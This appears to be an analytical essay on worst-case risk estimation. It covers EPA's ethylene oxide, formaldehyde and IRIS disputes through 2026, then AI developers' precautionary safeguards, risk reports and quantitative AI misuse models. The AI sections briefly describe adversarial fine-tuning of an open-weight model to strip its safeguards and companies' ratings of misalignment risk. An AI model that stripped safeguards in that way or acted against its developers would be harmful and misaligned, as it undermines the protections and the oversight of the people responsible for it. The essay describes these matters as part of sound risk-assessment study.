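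Much of this has a scientific explanation. For exposure, analysts know the formula and can measure how much water people drink or how long they live in one place. For potency, the biggest uncertainty is usually which model is right, and that is much harder to quantify. With five tumours in the low-dose group of the example, the straight line from the best-fit dose gives a risk of 11 in a million and the curve gives almost zero. The expected risk is therefore very nearly 11 in a million times the probability that the line is right. An expert panel that put that probability at 90 percent would report nine times the risk reported by a panel that put it at 10 percent, and no affordable animal experiment could show which panel was right.

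Evans and colleagues had foreseen this in 1992, warning that experts' judgements might sometimes be too speculative or too polarised to produce a credible distribution. They also pointed out that officials find it easier to act on a single protective number, especially when the law requires caution. An official who only has to decide whether the most exposed person's risk could exceed 1 in a million gains little from knowing the mean.

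Waiting for a better estimate can also delay protection. EPA began to refine its assessment of dioxin in 1991 and had still not finished in 2009. It kept its existing controls during those 18 years, but a chemical that EPA had not yet regulated would have had none.

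## From the ethylene oxide dispute to the end of IRIS, 2016 to 2026

IRIS was still publishing upper-bound potencies in 2016, when it released a new one for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Manufacturers and the state of Texas disputed the number for years. In April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator used that potency as the main example in a memorandum that ended IRIS.

### The potency of ethylene oxide

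EPA did not have to extrapolate from rats or mice, because it had good data on people. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had followed 17,530 workers from American sterilising plants, of whom 53 died of lymphoid cancers such as lymphoma. Among 5,139 women in the study, 233 developed breast cancer. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) reviewed EPA's calculation in *Ethylene Oxide Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk Factor* (2026). For lymphoid cancer it had three steps:

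1. *Fit a curve.* Risk rose steeply at low exposures and more gradually at high ones, so EPA used two straight lines that meet at 1,600 ppm-days, which is the total exposure from breathing 1 part per million for 1,600 days.
2. *Find the concentration that causes 1 percent extra risk.* The best estimate was 0.0075 parts per million, and the lower 95 percent limit was 0.0019.
3. *Draw a straight line from the lower limit to zero.* The slope is 0.01/0.0019, or about 5.3 per part per million. A version based on exposure in adulthood, which lets assessors adjust separately for children, is 4.8.

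Adding breast cancer brought the adult figure to 5.5 per part per million, or 0.003 per microgram per cubic metre. The best fits would have given about a third of that. The table compares this potency with some alternatives.

| Estimate | Potency per part per million | Concentration with a risk of 1 in a million (parts per trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2016 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| The same model without the upper limit | about 1.8 | 0.55 |
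| California, 1987, from animals | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Texas, 2020 | 0.0025 | 410 |

California's 1987 figure shows that a cautious method does not always give a high estimate. The state's scientists used animal data, a practice that critics of upper bounds usually complained about, and their estimate was less than a tenth of the best-fit estimate from the worker data.

Texas used data on the same workers as EPA but estimated a cancer potency about 2,200 times lower. Most of the difference came from the shape of the dose-response curve. Texas fitted a model with a single slope, which OEHHA found far too shallow at low exposures. In what it called a reality check, Texas used each model to predict how many workers should have died of lymphoid cancer, and EPA's model predicted far more deaths than occurred. But Texas had started from death rates in the general population, and people with jobs tend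 to be healthier than average, which could have inflated the predictions. In 2025 a National Academies committee, which Texas had asked to review its work, criticised both the model and the check.

The choice of curve therefore matters much more here than the confidence limit. Even so, it is hard to get an expected value near Texas's figure. Giving each model an even chance of being right yields about 0.9 per part per million, a sixth of EPA's value and more than 300 times Texas's.

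### Risk at natural levels

The human body makes small amounts of ethylene oxide, and industry's best-known objection to EPA's value was that it made these natural amounts look dangerous. Critics calculated that these amounts are at least 10,000 times the safe level implied by EPA's value.

IRIS did not set safe levels for carcinogens like ethylene oxide, but the critics' factor makes sense if "safe" means an upper-bound risk of 1 in a million. EPA's potency estimate puts that risk at 0.18 parts per trillion, while the natural amount would be equivalent to breathing about 1,800 parts per trillion. Texas's estimate puts it at 410 parts per trillion, which is also below the natural amount's equivalent.

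Most of the factor of 10,000 comes from the strict target. If a natural exposure carries a risk of 1 in 100, the dose with a risk of 1 in a million is 10,000 times lower, however accurate the potency estimate is. A better test is whether a natural risk of 1 in 100 is believable. OEHHA gives the average lifetime risk of lymphoid cancer as 3 percent. On the critics' assumptions, EPA's upper bound implies that the body's own ethylene oxide causes about 29 percent of those cancers, which seems high. The best fit implies about 7 percent, which would be too small a share to notice.

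Smokers offer another check on the risk estimates. Kirman and colleagues, whose work OEHHA discusses, pointed out that smokers have 7.5 times as much of a blood marker for ethylene oxide as non-smokers. If the marker tracks the dose, smokers should have about 2.9 times the usual rate of lymphoid cancer under the upper bound and 1.5 times under the best fit. In 2012, an international review found no link between smoking and lymphoid cancer, but a large American study found 1.4 times the usual rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in women who smoked. Together, these findings suggest that the true risk is below the upper bound, as EPA had said it probably was, but they are much weaker evidence that it is thousands of times lower.

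OEHHA rejects such comparisons. It says there is no sound way to convert the blood marker into a concentration in air, and that nobody has studied how natural ethylene oxide affects cancer rates.

### Two court rulings and an executive order

In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the National Marine Fisheries Service in a case about Maine's lobster fishery, whose gear can entangle North Atlantic right whales. The Service had relied on a worst-case projection of the whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong. The court overturned the Service's opinion because seeking out the worst case had skewed how the agency treated the evidence.

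That case arose under the Endangered Species Act, where the test is whether an action is *likely* to jeopardise a species. The Clean Air Act requires an ample margin of safety, so the ruling did not make EPA's upper bounds illegal. In 2024 the same court upheld EPA's use of the ethylene oxide value in a rule for chemical plants (*Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*), finding that the companies had not shown it to be arbitrary.

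President Trump cited the lobster case in a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". It also lets the White House budget office waive any of the order's requirements when there is good cause, and lets agency heads decide whether the order applies to national security and military matters.

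These exceptions can be read broadly, because the order does not define "overly precautionary" and almost any assumption in a risk assessment could be called pertinent to the decision. A 95 percent limit is also not obviously "highly unlikely" in the way the whale projection was. Another clause, which requires employees to document uncertainties, including how they spread through a model, comes closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted. An agency that did this thoroughly would have a probability distribution for the risk and could calculate its mean.

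### Formaldehyde and the threshold

Formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in wood products, plastics and textiles, had been a test case for EPA's defaults since the 1994 debate between Finkel and his opponents. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, EPA finished an evaluation that used the IRIS potency estimate and assumed that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose does. In December 2025 the agency published a draft that dropped the IRIS estimate and assumed a threshold instead.

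The new draft starts from 0.3 parts per million, based on irritation of the eyes, nose and throat. Assessors compare people's exposure with this concentration to find the margin between them. The National Law Review's *EPA Begins Public Comment Period on Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) reports that EPA reasons that preventing irritation will also prevent cancer. This reasoning holds only if formaldehyde does not cause cancer at doses too low to irritate.

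The change had a modest effect on the results. ProPublica found that the draft nearly doubles the amount of formaldehyde that EPA considers safe to inhale, whereas replacing a linear dose-response model with a threshold can in principle raise a limit a thousandfold. The January evaluation found an unreasonable risk to workers or consumers in 58 situations, and the draft reverses that finding in 5 of them, including one that involves making wood products. EPA still concluded that formaldehyde as a whole poses an unreasonable risk.

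The draft uses a threshold method, so it no longer allows an estimate of the number of cancer cases. ProPublica reports that EPA's earlier estimates put the average lifetime cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air at about 20 in a million, which amounts to up to about 100 cancers a year among 340 million people.

Both sides could cite expert reviews. EPA's chemicals advisory committee had criticised the agency for relying on the draft IRIS values, while the National Academies had supported IRIS's decision to reject a threshold. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, argued that the old values were unrealistically low, because formaldehyde is so common that cancers of the upper throat would be much more frequent if the values were right. The outdoor estimate does not support this argument, since 100 extra cases a year would be hard to detect, but many people breathe more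 formaldehyde indoors.

Two of the officials responsible, Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, had worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, where Dekleva had argued for the threshold in 2022. EPA told ProPublica that its ethics office had approved their involvement and that the draft corrected scientific mistakes. Tracey Woodruff, a scientist who had worked at EPA for 13 years, feared that companies would now want the same treatment for every carcinogen. Comments closed in February 2026. In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), published that October, the environmental group NRDC still described what EPA might do "if this effort is successful", and expected hexavalent chromium to be next.

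### EPA turns against its own value

In March 2026 EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based ethylene oxide limits it had set for sterilising plants in 2024. It gave two reasons in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). The first was that EPA now believed the Clean Air Act allows only one review of the risk that remains after an industry's technology standards take effect, and it had finished that review for sterilisers in 2006. The second was that it considered the 2016 potency estimate too uncertain to use.

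On the second point, EPA cited a 2019 memorandum by its own scientists. Using other models that fitted the data might have lowered the estimated potency by up to a factor of two, and using the central estimate might have lowered it by up to a factor of three. Together, the two changes could have lowered it by up to a factor of five.

EPA asked the public for data without proposing a new potency value, and said it would consider other values or ranges in future rules where necessary. It also cited two 2025 studies as examples of new evidence. One was an update on the sterilisation workers, and OEHHA counts it as strong evidence that the gas increases deaths from breast cancer. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* (2026) that neither study undermined the 2016 value and that one supported it.

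EPA (2026) also had a reason unrelated to cancer estimates, warning in a fact sheet that the 2024 rule threatened the supply of sterile medical equipment. The President had already given some plants two more years to comply. The trade-off between infections and cancer is serious, and of the kind that Nichols and Zeckhauser described for lead and benzene, but an agency can weigh the two risks without changing its estimate of either.

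The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, called the proposal "irretrievably flawed" in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026). Environmental and health groups argued in Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) that finalising it would be unlawful. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a final rule.

In California, by contrast, OEHHA proposed in May 2026 to replace its 1987 value with 0.003 per microgram per cubic metre, which is EPA's adult figure and 34 times the old one. A 2023 draft had proposed 0.0033. OEHHA had searched the studies published since 2016 and found no reason to change EPA's approach.

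The agreement is not fully independent, because OEHHA used data on the same workers and the same curve as EPA. OEHHA's director, Kris Thayer, also ran IRIS from 2017 to 2025 (Borst, *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise*, 2026), though the 2016 assessment came out before then. OEHHA later extended the comment period to 29 July (*Amendment to Notice of Public Comment Period and Workshops*, 2026), and a state scientific panel has to review the draft before California can adopt it.

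### The memorandum of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, sent the agency's senior officials a memorandum, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026). He repeated the old complaint that compounding many conservative assumptions can produce a "safe" level that is "orders of magnitude below naturally occurring levels".

Fotouhi's example was ethylene oxide, for which the "safe" level was 10,000 times below the natural one. But he also cited EPA's March proposal, in which the cautious choices accounted for a factor of five at most. Removing them would still leave the "safe" level at least 2,000 times below the natural one, so the example is poor evidence that assumptions had compounded. Fotouhi also described the gas as "five times safer" than the IRIS value implied, although according to the 2019 analysis, other choices could only have lowered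 the potency estimate by up to a factor of five.

Fotouhi's second argument was that one central office could not choose the assumptions well for every law. He wrote that estimating potency involves policy judgements, such as which curve to use and which population to protect, and that these should depend on the law that EPA is applying. He added that the offices that wrote rules had sometimes needed extra time to reconcile IRIS values with their own statutes, which delayed new standards.

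The memorandum made several changes:

- EPA's separate offices for air, water, chemicals and land will estimate potency themselves, as the pesticides programme already did.
- They should review past decisions that used IRIS values and decide whether to change them.
- States and other outside users should consider doing the same.
- The existing assessments stay online with a disclaimer, which EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* page carried in August 2026. It warns that the values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels".

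By then little of the programme remained. ProPublica had found in October 2025 that only 8 of the 55 scientists who worked on recent IRIS assessments were still in their jobs. EPA had also not published the assessment of PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, that IRIS had finished in April 2025.

ProPublica obtained the memorandum and asked former EPA staff about it. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has also worked for chemical companies and environmental groups, said anyone who wanted to ignore a permit or regulation could now claim the IRIS number behind it was invalid. Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund, who had worked on chemicals at EPA for more than 20 years, said the agency was "adopting the industry's talking points". ProPublica also reported that Fotouhi had represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide.

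EPA replied that the memorandum would not put people at risk or let anyone ignore a regulation, because changes to permits and standards must still go through a public process. It also said Fotouhi had met all his ethics obligations. The National Association of Manufacturers welcomed the decision under the title *In NAM-Supported Move, EPA Closes Chemical Risk Assessment Office*. It had complained that agencies used IRIS to justify overly burdensome rules.

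Critics also worried about independence. EPA had deliberately kept IRIS in its research office, away from the people who write rules. The Environmental Defense Fund objected in *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* that the memorandum removes this separation between science and policy.

### Radiation limits

The same dispute reached nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets maximum radiation doses for workers and the public, and requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold assumption. Under that assumption, every dose carries some risk, so reducing a dose that is already legal would still prevent some cancers.

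In 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the proposal would require stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. NRDC reports that the NRC acknowledged it could not refute the evidence against a safe threshold.

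If so, the proposal does not follow from an expected-value calculation. Suppose a plant can cut the doses of 1,000 workers by 1 millisievert each. At the usual estimate of about 5 percent per sievert, that would prevent 0.05 fatal cancers. Someone who thought the linear assumption had only an even chance of being right, and otherwise expected no harm, would still expect to prevent 0.025. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on its cost, which the word "reasonably" is meant to cover, but a rule that ignores all reductions below the limit treats their value as zero.

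The industry also used the comparison with nature. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reported in late November that the World Nuclear Association wanted to end a "double standard", in which regulators control tiny doses from planned human activities but not doses from food, the environment and flights. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Over 70 years that gives a risk of about 1 percent on the linear assumption, so the dose with a risk of 1 in a million is again about 10,000 times smaller than the natural dose. The comparison doesn't show whether small doses are harmful, but it is more useful for setting priorities, because reducing radon in homes may prevent more cancers for the same money than reducing small doses from a reactor.

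In July the NRC expected to finish its rule in the coming months. In late August it was still preparing to drop ALARA, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*. As with ethylene oxide, there was no sign of a final rule by early December.

### The changes by the standard of 1986

Fotouhi's complaint about stacked assumptions resembles the one in *The Perils of Prudence*, but his remedy differs because the memorandum does not ask any office to calculate an expected value. A law firm's analysis, *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), notes that the memorandum creates neither a new method nor a replacement set of toxicity values. Each office can choose different assumptions, which may be more or less cautious than the old ones.

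EPA handled the two chemicals similarly. For formaldehyde, it replaced a linear dose-response model with a threshold model, although an expected value would have required assigning a probability to each. For ethylene oxide, it could have published both the upper bound and the central estimate, but it used the gap between them as a reason to discard the potency estimate.

Fotouhi did agree with Nichols and Zeckhauser, and with Latin, that potency estimates contain value judgements. Letting the office that writes the rule make those judgements could make it clearer who is responsible for them. But if the same office estimates the risk and chooses the margin of safety, it may be harder to tell how much of a low number comes from science and how much from policy.

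The new arrangement could also make conservatism more uneven, and unevenness was the main complaint in 1986. If the air office keeps using upper limits that are three times the expected risk while the water office switches to expected values, an air pollutant that is half as dangerous as a water pollutant will look one and a half times as dangerous. Targ and colleagues expect that offices may end up with different standards and risk models. EPA has told a new science office to coordinate them, but that office reports to the administrator and has no common method to enforce.

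IRIS estimates were never equally conservative across chemicals either, but IRIS gave each chemical one potency that every EPA office could use. That matters at a Superfund site, where EPA adds up the risks from several chemicals, and for a pollutant like formaldehyde that people encounter at work, at home and outdoors.

Reviewing the old values one at a time can also distort comparisons between chemicals, because companies have most reason to challenge the potencies that cost them the most money. If EPA lowers those and leaves the rest of its more than 500 assessments unchanged, the challenged chemicals will look safer than the others whether or not they are. Finkel had warned of this when EPA cut its estimate for methylene chloride. An agency could avoid the problem by recalculating every potency in the same way, but that would take a central staff of toxicologists and statisticians. EPA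 has just reassigned most of its central staff.

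## Where AI risk assessment uses worst-case reasoning, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of IRIS and no standard formula like potency times dose. They usually test what a model can do and decide whether it needs stricter safeguards, without calculating a probability of harm. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Outside researchers have begun to quantify AI risk, mostly by multiplying best guesses instead of upper bounds.

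### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In 2025, a model crossed one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 because it "could not rule out the need" for them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tested. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, did not come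 close to the ASL-3 threshold.

Anthropic's rules put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The company said stricter protections applied both to models that reached a threshold and to models it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software. OpenAI rated a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could, but treated it as High as a precaution. It gave almost word for word the same reason when it classified GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing ChatGPT agent without the corresponding safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

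These decisions resemble EPA's screening, in which a hazard gets further attention unless a cautious test clears it. But EPA's upper limit has a stated confidence level, and another scientist can recalculate it. "Cannot rule out" is a yes-or-no judgment that could describe a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance of danger.

A developer could attach a confidence level to at least part of the evidence. Suppose 20 novices attempt a difficult laboratory task with a model's help and all fail. The 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is then about 14 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If 200 novices all fail, the limit is 1.5 percent. As in the animal experiments, the limit depends heavily on the size of the study. It would account only for chance error, not for whether the task resembles what a real attacker would have to do.

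A precaution like this does not require an exaggerated risk estimate. Under Talbot Page's 1978 rule, a small probability of danger justifies a safeguard if missing the danger would be far worse than a false alarm. The ASL-3 protections, which included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related material and more than 100 security controls against model theft, were much less drastic than withholding the model. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have made the right decision on expected value alone, but they published neither the probabilities nor the estimated losses needed to check this.

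Screening also depends on later refinement. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. By July 2026 its policy was to maintain or strengthen the protections, making a reversible precaution standard practice.

### From thresholds to written arguments

Anthropic's original policy was stricter about what happened at a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

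This system needed tests that could show which side of a threshold a model was on. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's update log that determining this was "becoming increasingly difficult" for the threshold on automating AI research. The company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but the decision was more subjective than the company would have liked. It rewrote the policy later that month.

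Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For basic chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to all its recommendations unless other companies follow them too. It does promise a Risk Report every three to six months, which will assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

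The policy does not say what probability counts as "significantly more likely" or how sure a developer must be. An earlier version mentioned a sixfold buffer for increases in model scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating them was low.

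Risk Reports rate risk in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Anthropic had shown some unpublished material to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic published its second report in August. According to a news story on Webull, the company raised its rating for misaligned AI, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, adds that the company had also become less sure of its rating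 for automated research, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests.

The misalignment rating includes a deliberate margin for uncertainty, much like an upper bound. Anthropic disclosed that it had added this margin, whereas EPA's assessors often left officials to guess about theirs. But nobody can say how large Anthropic's margin is, because "low" and "very low" have no numerical definitions. Readers also can't tell whether "low" means the same for misalignment as for biological weapons.

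The second report also revealed a risk that the first had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters left some conversations uncovered for eleven months, and that Anthropic used a Claude model to search them. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate tests of the safeguards, plus a random 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that other problems it did not know about were now more likely. The error was a false assumption about the safeguards, so a cautious reading of the test results would not have corrected it.

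GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that drew on company policies like Anthropic's. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, explicitly requires signatories to decide what level of risk is acceptable and add a safety margin for possible errors. For example, a model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or users may get around the safeguards. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk, but the Code does not specify its size. Companies may express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution.

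The Code's margin therefore applies to limits, as does the "adequate margin of safety" in the drinking water law. In principle, a company could estimate the risk neutrally and add the margin afterwards, keeping the two steps separate as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted. A company that had already raised its rating because of uncertainty would be adding a second margin.

### A worst-case test of an open model

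OpenAI came closest to a literal worst-case estimate before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back or stop people from removing the safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore asked how capable a skilled and well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

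Wallace and colleagues produced modified versions of gpt-oss and compared them with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and with competitors' open-weight models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's tests, but about as well on a set of outside biology tests. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI took these findings into account when it decided to publish the model.

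This is the same logic as EPA's screening test with the "porch potato", who never leaves the most polluted spot. EPA's test gives an upper bound on exposure, because nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day there. But the result from Wallace and colleagues is a lower bound on the worst case, because researchers find only the abilities they manage to bring out of a model, and a better attacker may bring out more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used limited data and fairly simple tools.

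The comparison with competitors was biased the other way, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other open-weight models. They compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the others' ordinary performance. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

A second weakness is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the last, the risk would end up 63 percent higher. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended assessing the absolute risk as well.

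### Multiplying attackers, attempts and harm

Three publications from 2025 estimate probabilities or losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack for the non-profit SaferAI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025).

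| | Murray and colleagues | Righetti | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they estimate | Annual economic losses | Annual deaths from attacks by lone actors | Annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| Inputs | Best guesses with ranges | Best guesses with ranges | Each participant's probability |
| Assumption about AI | Attackers have full access to its dangerous abilities | It crosses two thresholds, with no new safeguards | It reaches a stated test result |
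| Central figure | Mean | Median | Median participant |
| Range reported | Middle 50 percent | 5th to 95th percentile | 95 percent confidence interval for the median |

Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimate the loss assuming AI gives attackers no significant help. They then ask how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain cybersecurity test problems. Experts give a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer turns these answers into probability distributions and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation.

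Random sampling avoids most of the compounding that EPA's critics objected to. If analysts set four equally uncertain lognormal factors at their 95th percentiles, the product would be at about the 99.95th. Random draws instead combine high values of some factors with low values of others. The program also takes all the factors in each draw from the same expert, which preserves any consistent optimism or pessimism in that expert's estimates.

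The mean depends heavily on the highest plausible value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 10, the mean is 23.5 with a range of 1 to 100 and 10.8 with a range of 5 to 20. Narrowing the range more than halves the mean, even though the best guess is the same. This helps explain the odd result that current AI seemed to *reduce* the expected losses from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues used a language model to imitate experts, and it often gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates without AI.

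Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. Their estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human experts also assigned so much probability to very large losses that the mean was above the middle 50 percent of outcomes. The reported range therefore leaves out the outcomes that contribute most to the mean.

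The most cautious assumption is that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of the AI and that safeguards don't get in the way. The researchers also picked scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the average increase across the nine scenarios is probably higher than for cyberattacks in general. On the other hand, they counted only economic harm. They hope such models will help defenders rank threats and governments set limits, but they advise against basing decisions on the current numbers.

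### Deaths from a rare event

Righetti's model has six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first factor is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. The next two are the chance that such a person could make a virus and the chance that they could avoid being stopped. "Intent" is the small share who would try in a given year. Righetti estimates each factor from case studies, surveys and interviews, and calculates the result for three levels of education.

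In the main scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, because Righetti considers people with less training less likely to try. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90 percent range: 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

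Righetti applies these inputs, which are not deliberately high, to a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which AI has reached the two thresholds and nobody has added safeguards. EPA's early assessors similarly assumed that a chemical caused cancer in people, rather than multiplying the risk by the probability that it did. If AI has only an even chance of having reached the thresholds, the expected annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.6 percent instead of 1.0 percent.

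Righetti calls 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they match the medians in a chart of the results. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the means are about four times as high, around 8,000 and 58,000.

This matters because Righetti compares the estimate with a limit. The increase of 12,000 deaths is equivalent to about $100 billion, which Righetti takes as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, whose median rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. At the same value per death, that increase is worth about $50 billion, half the limit. But the reviewers' ranges were even wider, and if their distributions are also lognormal, the mean rises by around 30,000 deaths, or $250 billion, which is well above the limit.

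The model covers only one kind of attack. Righetti notes that state biological weapons programmes and anthrax attacks need separate analysis, so the total biological risk from AI could be much higher.

### What a median of experts shows

In the survey, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

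A median gives no extra weight to very worried experts. If five people estimate a risk at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent, the median is 0.3 percent and the mean is 2.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's chart shows how precisely the survey measured the median, not how much the experts disagreed. Similarly, Superfund's confidence limit on a site's average contamination does not show how much contamination varies across the site.

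The participants also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI models were also protected against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. An estimate that leaves out safeguards, like Righetti's, could therefore be about three times too high if governments and companies adopt both measures.

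The experts' largest known error was to underestimate how soon AI would match the top virologists. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By the median expert's reckoning, the higher risk estimate of 1.5 percent then applied. Yet OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison for gpt-oss. A model that scored below o3 could therefore pass OpenAI's screen and still have abilities that the surveyed experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk.

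## Would worst-case AI estimates misdirect safety effort?

Nobody seems to have applied the criticism of EPA's upper bounds directly to AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein comes closest in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, where he warns that a society could use up its money guarding against one possible catastrophe after another. But nothing in the 1986 argument is special to chemicals. High estimates would misdirect AI safety work under three conditions:

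- Money or staff are limited, so work on one hazard takes resources from another.
- Some hazards are much more uncertain than others.
- People use the high estimates to rank hazards, and not only to screen them.

### Testing the conditions

Safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 percent at one of them, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A worried company could hire more people, but experienced researchers take time to train. In the short run, assigning a team to study biological weapons takes it away from other work.

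AI hazards also differ greatly in how uncertain they are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts answered up to three times and could revise their answers after seeing what the others thought. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Past losses from cybercrime are some guide to future ones, but misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power have no such record.

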